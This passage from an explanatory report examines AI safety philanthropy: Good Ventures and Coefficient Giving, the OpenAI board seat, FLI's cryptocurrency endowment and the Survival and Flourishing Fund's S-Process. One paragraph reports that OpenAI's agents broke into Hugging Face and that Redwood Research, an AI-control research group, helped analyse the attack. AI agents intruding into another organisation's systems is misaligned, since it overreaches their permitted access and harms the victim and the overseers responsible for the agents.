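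The complaint refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". In a charity-law case, the state would have to separate them and examine what the Foundation's own directors knew, whether the committee had the staff it needed, and why it did not step in. Courts usually give directors a lot of room to make mistakes in good faith, so the state would probably find such a case harder to prove than one about a misleading statement to customers. It could seek remedies aimed at the Foundation's supervision, such as an order to give the committee its own inspectors, but Delaware would handle disputes over who sits on the board.

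The suit may still produce evidence for such a case, because the state can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's leaders under oath. Under the October 2025 memorandum, the attorney general remains free to bring such a case, and disputes over the memorandum's terms go to the San Francisco court already hearing the state's suit.

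## Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside groups to analyse the attack. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. Coefficient Giving had granted Redwood $36 million the previous November (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who fund more AI safety research than any other private donors. They gave to OpenAI in its early years, later invested in its competitor Anthropic, and have since moved that investment into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name.

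### How the money reaches researchers

Moskovitz and Tuna started Good Ventures, a private foundation, in 2011. According to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, by June 2024 it had taken in $6.1 billion in contributions, paid out $1.6 billion, and held assets of $7.9 billion. It pays its directors nothing, and Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated in 2025 that the foundation had no employees. It relies on others to find and check its grants.

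Those people work for Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became a separate organisation in June 2017, as Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, announced. The name covers several legal entities, which Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes. Staff who investigate grants mostly work for a limited liability company, and those who do research work for a nonprofit. Neither of these makes grants. They recommend them, and one of the following usually pays:

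| Who pays | Legal form | What the tax return shows |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation | Every recipient, with amount and purpose |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors | Public charity that pools several donors' money | US recipients of more than $5,000, but no names of donors or foreign recipients |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | 501(c)(4) organisation | The same, and the IRS doesn't receive the donors' names either |
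| Donor-advised funds | Accounts at public charities | The sponsor's US recipients, without the account that paid |

Tuna chairs the boards of both the company and the research nonprofit. Moskovitz and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, also sit on both, and each board has a fourth member. The couple therefore hold half the seats on each board of the organisation that advises them. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, but it can hardly act against its main donors' wishes.

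### What the public can see

Each of Coefficient Giving's funds publishes a list of its grants. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that the lists include "the vast majority" of them, and entries usually appear within a few months. No law requires the funds to publish these lists. When a donor-advised fund pays for a grant, the list is usually the only public record that connects the grant to Moskovitz and Tuna.

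Good Ventures' tax return probably doesn't cover all of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's giving. In its renaming announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion, but Good Ventures had disbursed only $1.6 billion by June 2024. Later grants explain part of the difference. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion in 2025 and about two thirds as much in 2024, some of it from other donors. Roughly another $1 billion of the couple's giving therefore probably went through donor-advised funds and other channels.

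Some grants are missing from the voluntary list. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave three reasons for leaving them out: the recipient's safety, its privacy, and the risk that opponents in a political dispute would use the information to prepare. If Good Ventures Foundation pays for one of these grants, it must still name the recipient on its return. If a donor-advised fund pays a group abroad, the sponsor's return gives only a region and an amount, so neither the list nor the return connects that group to the couple. The funder can therefore control how visible a sensitive grant will be by choosing which entity pays for it. The limited liability company files no public return, so its investments can stay private too.

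The organisation also volunteers less information than it used to. *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes a step back from its early ideal of explaining nearly everything about its grants. In 2023 it stopped naming most individuals who received money and removed some names from old pages. In mid-2025 it stopped writing the short summaries that had accompanied most grants since 2012. Readers can still learn who got how much, usually long before it would appear in a tax return, but they learn less about why the grants were made.

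### How much goes to AI safety

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training and recruiting people for the field:

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It said it was moving quickly because its leaders think AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because they want research groups to grow before many new donors arrive.

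An independent list, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total higher, at about $400 million. It added up the public grants of two whole funds, which probably include work that the organisation's own figure leaves out. The list also allows a rough comparison with other funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
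| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Others on the list | About $30 million | About $50 million |
| **Total** | **About $550 million** | **About $1.8 billion** |

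On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the philanthropic money in 2025 and is expected to supply a little over half in 2026. Using Coefficient Giving's own lower figure for 2025, its share that year was about 70 per cent. The totals leave out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, and they count some money twice where one funder gives through another. The 2026 figures are also partly guesswork. For example, the bulletin estimated Longview's total by doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation owns a quarter of an AI company, and if it is therefore not counted as an outside funder, Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 rises to about 65 per cent.

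Much of the money goes to a few organisations. The last three rows of the next table come from GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which extracts them from the foundation's return for the year to June 2023:

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for alignment research, which Geoffrey Irving leads |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Control of AI systems that may misbehave |
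| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data on the progress and economics of AI |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $17.9 million | Research on technology policy |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million | Fellowships in government |
| RAND Corporation | $10.5 million | Policy research |

The grant to Resolution, Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, nearly equals everything it committed to the field in 2024.

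### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, and Good Ventures became one of OpenAI's early donors. The $30 million was a little over a fifth of the donations OpenAI reported through 2021. OpenAI could spend the money on anything, but the grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board. According to *OpenAI general support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017), Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

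The same page disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. It also disclosed that he was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

The page's disclosure about housemates went far beyond what the law required, since tax returns don't cover living arrangements. It let readers judge whether friends of OpenAI's staff could assess OpenAI fairly. But the conflict of interest remained, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

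Open Philanthropy wrote that its case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all a role in OpenAI's approach to safety. By its own account, it was paying mainly for influence. Hoffman took this explanation at face value in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if OpenAI really had a good $30 million safety programme in need of a funder, but that the explanation would then have badly misrepresented the grant.

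It is hard to tell how much influence Open Philanthropy gained from its seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky served until 2021, and during his term OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary and took Microsoft's first billion dollars. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter warned that nobody can easily show what a single director changed, and named no decision that had gone differently. Karnofsky has since defended the seat as a chance to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage, while accepting that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself.

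Critics say that the grant helped to start the race that Open Philanthropy feared. The forum reply disputed that OpenAI might not have existed without the money. OpenAI's returns mostly support the reply, since the company already had rich backers and spent $11 million in 2016, before the grant. But this also weakens the case for the grant, because a charity with other donors has less reason to listen to any one of them. A clearer effect came in 2021, when Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at the Georgetown centre it funded, joined the board as Karnofsky left. Two years later she voted to dismiss Altman. Whether or not she was right, the funder's circle had supplied a director willing to use the charity's powers, although the grant gave Open Philanthropy no say over her vote.

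### The 2024 withdrawals

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not by default enter new ones in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area, and it planned to keep increasing its giving in most focus areas. Berger shared the announcement in a forum post with the same title, *An update from Good Ventures*. One commenter pointed out that Moskovitz still gave more to the commenter's favourite causes than anyone else on Earth.

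The announcement did not name the causes. Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that he would not go into particular decisions because more detail would give critics more to attack. Outsiders had to piece the list together from what grantees heard and from what Good Ventures later took back. In October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to three kinds of work:

- research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally;
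- a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, case by case;
- some research on the long-term future of civilisation.

Forum users had also named work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and projects connected to the rationalist community. That community is devoted to clearer reasoning and overlaps heavily with AI safety.

These sums were small for Good Ventures but could be most of the budget of a group that had depended on it. The usual alternative source of funding had disappeared when the FTX exchange collapsed in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, asked its readers for $3 million in late 2024 and also relied on Tallinn's money. Other funders partly filled the gap for work on digital minds. Longview now has a fund for the subject, and Macroscopic Ventures lists the welfare of AI systems among its priorities.

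The break with Lightcone did not last either. In 2026 its head, Oliver Habryka, announced a new grantmaking programme called Lightcone Commons. The bulletin lists Moskovitz among its first funders, along with Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund. Most of the excluded subjects therefore survived the year or two that the exclusion lasted, but grant lists don't show how many researchers left the field in the meantime or never entered it.

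### How applicants adapt to one main funder

The donors themselves decided on the withdrawals. Berger had prepared grantees for this kind of change earlier in 2024, when he wrote that he was working more closely with Tuna and Moskovitz than before and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. When a donor gives an instruction like this, grantees at least know who made the decision, and they can argue with it or look for money elsewhere.

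Applicants also adapt to what they believe the funder wants, even without instructions. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, participants disagreed about whether Good Ventures had a hard rule against "right-coded" projects (those associated with conservatives). One thought that it had a strong left-leaning bias but would often overcome it for a good enough project. If so, a conservative policy group that had heard only of a hard rule might never apply for a grant it could have won. The vagueness of the 2024 announcement made such mistakes more likely.

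Coefficient Giving also shapes the field openly. According to the bulletin, it usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications, so a group has to come to its staff's attention first. Its staff encourage grantees to propose bigger plans, with more money for computing power and higher salaries, and it helps create organisations it thinks should exist. These practices are sensible and bring useful expertise, but a laboratory that triples in size with one funder's encouragement becomes harder for others to sustain if that funder withdraws.

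Coefficient Giving's fast grantmaking concentrates judgement further. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. According to the bulletin, about 70 people work on Coefficient Giving's AI grants, or roughly one for every $14 million it expects to give in 2026. Researchers benefit from quick answers but depend on the tastes of a few people, many of whom know one another.

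Some of this would happen with any large funder, and government agencies follow fashions in research too. But a scientist rejected by one agency can often try another, while in AI safety the next largest funder in 2025 had less than a sixth as much to give.

### Fellowships in Washington

In October 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers across Washington. Its main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical knowledge and pays them to work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network of advisers was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also said the policies it favoured, such as licences for the most powerful models, could protect leading companies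 from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that the fellows were there to carry out a funder's agenda. Horizon, responding on behalf of its fellows, said that it took no positions on policy and that host offices chose the fellows and directed their work. Such fellowships also long predate the dispute; the American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, with money from many sponsors.

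In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures made its three largest grants to the Georgetown centre, Horizon and RAND, all of which advise or staff the government. Together they received $40 million, about 13 per cent of Good Ventures' grants that year. Its payments to Horizon and RAND were for general support, which a private foundation may give even to a charity that lobbies.

The evidence that the funder controlled the fellows is much weaker. Politico did not show that it had told any fellow what to write. The funder's critics have a better argument about selection. If one donor pays for many of the young experts who understand AI, and most of those experts come from circles that worry about catastrophe, officials will hear a great deal about catastrophe without anyone giving an order. But congressional offices had few people who understood the technology, and the offices could have refused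 the help. Whether the fellowships distorted policy depends on whether officials would otherwise have had more balanced advice or just less advice, and nobody has measured that.

The dispute also shows the value of voluntary disclosure. With the usual extension, Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for that year was not due until May 2024, seven months after Politico's article, but Open Philanthropy had already listed grants to Horizon on its website.

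The couple can use the Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organisation, for lobbying and other openly political work. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* reports that the fund made 29 grants totalling $16.8 million in 2024. The largest was apparently $11.5 million.

### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna were among the first investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. The company went public on 19 November 2026. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from that day, which says the couple transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The stake is now worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to say which nonprofit received it.

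The transfer deals with the simplest conflict of interest, in which the couple get richer because groups they fund speak well of Anthropic. Moskovitz has also used his position to criticise the company, telling the Times that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. But if the nonprofit that holds the shares also funds AI safety research, the research budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

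Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, makes the most sweeping accusation on this point. He says that Good Ventures Foundation holds the Anthropic shares, which rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and make up most of its portfolio. He concludes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot judge Anthropic independently because its funders would suffer if the company failed, and he describes METR as being on Anthropic's payroll.

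Bass's post is a weak source for these figures, and the couple have not confirmed where the shares are. Anyone can check part of the claim against Good Ventures' Form 990-PF, which lists each shareholding. The return for the year to June 2025 was due by May 2026. If the shares went to a public charity or a donor-advised fund, the recipient's return would show only broad totals. The couple had a tax reason to prefer one of those, since donors can generally deduct the full value of unlisted shares given to a public charity, but little more than what they paid for shares given to a private foundation.

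Even if Bass is right about the location, the conclusion doesn't follow. He gives no example of a finding that METR softened, and a research group is not on a company's payroll just because its funder owns shares in that company. The incentive is real but indirect, because a damaging report on Anthropic would have to lower the share price enough to shrink the nonprofit's assets, and the nonprofit would then have to cut that group's grant. A research group is more likely to worry that its funder's leaders are close to the company. Karnofsky, who married Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and later joined Anthropic.

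The same interest could bias work on Anthropic's competitors. Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's worst security failure while funded largely by grants from people whose nonprofit gains if customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI still chose Redwood, which suggests that it trusted the group's competence and fairness. The nonprofit could settle such doubts most simply by identifying itself and selling its Anthropic shares, which is much easier now that they trade publicly. It would then give up any further gains, which could pay for a lot of research.

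### Other donors

Open Philanthropy always meant to advise more than one donor, but it began to do so in earnest only in 2024. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that fitted its founders' plan to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, so further growth would have to come from other donors. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as part of its effort to work with more donors. It turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can join, and it offers free advice to people who want to give at least $250,000 a year.

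According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. The second figure is about a fifth of everything Coefficient Giving directed that year. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this outside money had gone mostly to global health. The best-known example is a fund against lead poisoning, to which twelve partners committed $125 million. AI safety funding remained much more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna than Coefficient Giving's funding as a whole.

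The next donors to AI safety may well come from the AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Before that IPO, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI going public would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would come to about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and nobody has promised the full amount.

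Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger replied that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry between the companies' leaders. He also said he had no idea how much Anthropic's staff would give, since they will each decide for themselves.

With several hundred new donors, a line of research would be much less likely to end because one couple changed their minds. The new donors would do less to make research independent of the industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook and could keep funding research if Anthropic's shares collapsed, but a donor whose entire wealth is in those shares could not. That donor's money would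 be most likely to run out after a serious accident, when outside investigators would be needed most.

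## The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, have both given large sums to reduce the dangers of AI. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars and kept no control over how it was spent. Tallinn gives money in yearly rounds through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a changing group of advisers recommends grants and he makes the final decision. Tallinn has also sat on FLI's board since its founding.

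### Musk's $10 million for research

FLI was less than a year old when Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015. The money funded what FLI's *Finances* describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI invited researchers to apply, had outside experts review nearly 300 proposals, and awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that July. Open Philanthropy contributed a little over $1 million.

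Musk had much less influence at FLI than he later had at OpenAI, where he co-chaired the board and made quarterly payments. FLI no longer accepts money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them. OpenAI still subpoenaed FLI in its dispute with Musk.

### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

The creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, sent Buterin a huge number of tokens without asking him, apparently to attract buyers. When the price rose sharply in the spring of 2021, he gave some of the tokens to charities, including FLI, and destroyed most of the rest.

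A charity records donated property at its market value on the day it arrives, which for a traded token is the number of tokens multiplied by the price. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a website run by a conservative research group, puts the gift at $665.8 million. This method works better for shares in a large company than for a memecoin, because the memecoin's quoted price comes from fairly small trades and anyone who tries to sell a huge holding at once will push it down.

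Buterin expected FLI to cash out no more than $10 million to $25 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. FLI raised about $500 million, at least twenty times as much but still about $166 million less than the recorded value. The difference could come from a falling price, the effect of FLI's own sales, or unsold tokens. Timing mattered a great deal because Shiba Inu lost more than half its value within weeks of the gift and then reached a record high in October.

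### How a charity can stay public after such a gift

A gift this large would normally cost a charity its public status. Suppose FLI had received $25 million from small donors over the same five years, all of which counted as public support. Only 2 per cent of total support, or $13.8 million, could count from Buterin:

$$\frac{\$13.8\text{m} + \$25\text{m}}{\$690.8\text{m}} = 5.6\%$$

That is below the 10 per cent a nonprofit needs before it can argue that its "facts and circumstances" make it a public charity. FLI would have needed about $58 million from small donors to reach 10 per cent.

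The "unusual grant" exclusion could solve this by removing the gift from both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Buterin's gift fits the conditions well, since he did not found FLI or sit on its board, and the amount surprised even him. The IRS also considers whether the donor imposed material restrictions, and FLI calls the gift "unconditional". FLI still publishes a Form 990, the return that public charities file. That return would show whether FLI used the exclusion, which its finances page does not mention.

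The exclusion doesn't cover what the money earns. A $300 million endowment that pays 3 per cent a year in interest and dividends adds $45 million to total support over five years. The charity then needs $22.5 million of public support to reach one third, or $5 million to reach 10 per cent. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI took in only $624,714 in 2023, $600,000 of it from one person. Five years like that would bring in about $3.1 million. FLI can reduce the problem by investing for growth or attracting grants from donor-advised funds.

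If FLI did become a private foundation, it could easily meet the payout requirement. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, about 9 per cent of the $500 million it had raised from the tokens. But it would have to stop lobbying, which has become an important part of its work.

### Where the money goes

FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and paid for most of the year from its endowment:

| Spending in 2025 | Amount | Share |
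|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | $26.7 million | 58% |
| Contractors and professional fees | $6.5 million | 14% |
| Media and outreach | $5.8 million | 13% |
| Staff | $5.0 million | 11% |
| Events and travel | $1.7 million | 4% |
| Office and other costs | $0.5 million | 1% |

At this rate, $500 million would last almost eleven years without investment income. FLI spends more on media and outreach than on its staff.

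The figure for grants does not separate money given to independent research groups from money given to bodies connected to FLI, such as the Future of Life Foundation, which helps to start new organisations. Form 990 is more useful for this because a charity must list its related organisations and its larger transfers to them. Such a transfer is not necessarily money spent, since the related body may still hold it.

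FLI also lobbies in Brussels and has an entry in the EU Transparency Register, a public list of groups that try to influence European institutions. A non-commercial group on the register must name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of its budget. This comes close to the rule for dominant donors that American law lacks, although it covers only groups that lobby the EU.

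### Buterin's objections

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI. According to BingX, he said it had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He also thought some of the proposals he criticised relied on safeguards that would prove too fragile, both in AI models and in tools for making biological material. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) adds that he warned against centralised AI safety policies and large-scale lobbying.

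FLI had become more political. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it has campaigned for legal limits on AI since then. However, more than half of its 2025 spending went to grants to other organisations, so Buterin's description may not fit everything his gift pays for.

He had no legal means of changing FLI's direction. He is not a director, and FLI says that its largest donor has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. The January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit would hardly help him, because it lets a donor enforce a charitable trust only if the gift had a specific purpose. An attorney general could act if FLI abandoned its charitable purposes, but campaigning about AI is a normal activity for a charity concerned with dangerous technology.

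Buterin could have restricted the gift in writing, for example to pandemic research. A restriction would have given him a better claim in court, but it would have weakened FLI's case for the unusual grant exclusion. He also had little reason to negotiate terms if he thought he was giving $10 million to $25 million.

FLI regards the arrangement as a guarantee of independence, and with good reason. It can refuse money from AI companies and governments and criticise anyone without worrying about next year's budget. The endowment also protects it from a donor who thinks it has gone wrong, because the five directors who control FLI do not need to persuade Buterin or anyone else to keep giving.

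### How Tallinn's fund is organised

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs a website and a process for assessing applications, while the money stays with the donors until they approve the grants. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Tallinn had funded. SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and a company called Survival and Flourishing Corp runs the software and pays some of the grants.

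This makes SFF's website the best public record of Tallinn's giving, since the community foundation's tax return does not link grants to accounts. For example, InfluenceWatch lists the community foundation among FLI's funders, while *Future of Life Institute*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists $500,000 from SFF. Both entries may refer to the same money.

The totals have grown quickly, and since 2023 they have been well above what SFF told applicants to expect. The figures through 2024 come from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with rounds in the same year added together:

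| Year | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026, main round only | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised.

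### The S-Process

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works in six steps:

1. An organisation applies and is considered for a "speculation grant", a smaller sum that it can receive within about a month. The people who approve these grants, called speculators, are chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser.
2. Applicants that receive one go on to the recommenders, who read the applications and investigate those that interest them.
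3. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do after the applicant has already received a given amount. The curve usually slopes down, because the first $100,000 matters more than the tenth.
4. The recommenders discuss their views and adjust their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar.
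6. A program uses both sets of curves to divide the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result before he approves it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Applications that were refused one rarely reached the recommenders, so the figure does not show what share of all applicants received one.

### An example with $1 million

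Suppose a funder has $1 million, two recommenders called Ana and Ben, and two applicants, a laboratory and a policy group. All the curves are straight lines, and each person's scores matter only relative to that person's other scores:

| Whose curve | Value of the first dollar | Value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| Funder, on letting Ana decide | 10 | $1 million |
| Funder, on letting Ben decide | 6 | $1 million |
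| Ana, on the laboratory | 10 | $1 million |
| Ana, on the policy group | 0 | – |
| Ben, on the laboratory | 4 | $500,000 |
| Ben, on the policy group | 8 | $500,000 |

The program hands out the money in small amounts, say $1,000 at a time. Each amount goes to the recommender whom the funder currently values most, and that recommender passes it to the applicant where it would do the most good. The program then updates the curves and repeats the step.

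The first $400,000 all goes through Ana, and she gives it to the laboratory. By then the funder's value for her next dollar has fallen from 10 to 6, the same as for Ben's first, so the program starts to alternate between them. It stops when the money runs out, with the two values equal. If Ana allocates $a$ million and Ben $b$ million, then:

$$10(1-a) = 6(1-b), \qquad a+b=1, \qquad \text{so } a=0.625 \text{ and } b=0.375$$

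Ana gives her $625,000 to the laboratory. Ben also sees some value in the laboratory, but by his turn it already has $400,000, and another dollar there is worth only 0.8 to him. He gives his whole $375,000 to the policy group, where even his last dollar is worth 2.

Ana's low opinion of the policy group made no difference. Even if she thought it harmful and scored it at minus 8, it would still get $375,000 under the S-Process, whereas a plain average of the two opinions would give it nothing. SFF intends this because it wants to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This helps unusual ideas, but it also means that one enthusiast can outweigh several people who see a danger.

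The funder's curves matter just as much. If he valued Ben as highly as Ana, each would allocate $500,000, and the policy group would gain $125,000 even if no one's opinion of the group changed. If he set Ben's curve to zero, the laboratory would get the whole $1 million.

### The 2025 round

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025. Some speculation grants exceeded the later recommendations, which brought the total to $34.92 million. About $29 million of the recommended money went to work on AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum.

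The twelve recommenders worked in three groups. The Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to use it to help people with little power. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the total for each:

| Group | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
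| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Simulated average of all recommenders | – | – | $3.58 million | – |

On average, a Freedom recommender allocated nearly eight times as much as a Fairness recommender. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom group more, or the Fairness group may have found fewer applications it wanted to fund. The published totals are consistent with both explanations, but they show that the two groups had unequal influence despite having the same number of seats. The last row comes from a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, which partly corrects for lone enthusiasts.

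About $9.7 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The applicant chooses the matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, chose $0.25 from Tallinn for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the calculation. One purpose of the scheme is to make applicants less dependent on SFF.

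### The 2026 round and a second funder

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2026. The grants on SFF's list add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz. His arrival made SFF less dependent on one person but didn't bring a new donor to the field, since he was already the main donor behind the largest AI safety funder.

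The two men often gave very different amounts to the same applicant:

| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $243,000 |
| METR | $2,201,000 | None |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |

Moskovitz's largest grant went to Lightcone, which had lost Good Ventures' support after 2024. The differences suggest that the result depends heavily on the funder, though they don't necessarily reflect what each man thought of an applicant, since one funder's money can make the other's less necessary.

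SFF also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each.

### Conflicts of interest and what SFF publishes

AI safety is a small field, so people who know enough to judge an application often know the applicant. SFF has disclosure and conflict-of-interest policies for recommenders, and its published figures let outsiders check some of the results. In 2025 the Main Track recommenders included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI that year, but 97 per cent of it came from the Freedom Track, on which neither man served. The Main Track did recommend $251,000 for a research programme that MIRI partly hosted, and the figures do not show which recommenders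 supported that grant.

Three of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous, so nobody outside can make the same check for them. Speculators may be anonymous too.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which can refuse to process a grant it considers too risky, added a review step in 2026 by asking nine organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names only four of the nine. Three of those, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received grants in the same round. They know the field well, but they were commenting in confidence on groups that might compete with them for money. The company shares the number of positive and negative opinions with recommenders and speculators, but shows individual answers only to its own staff and the funders.

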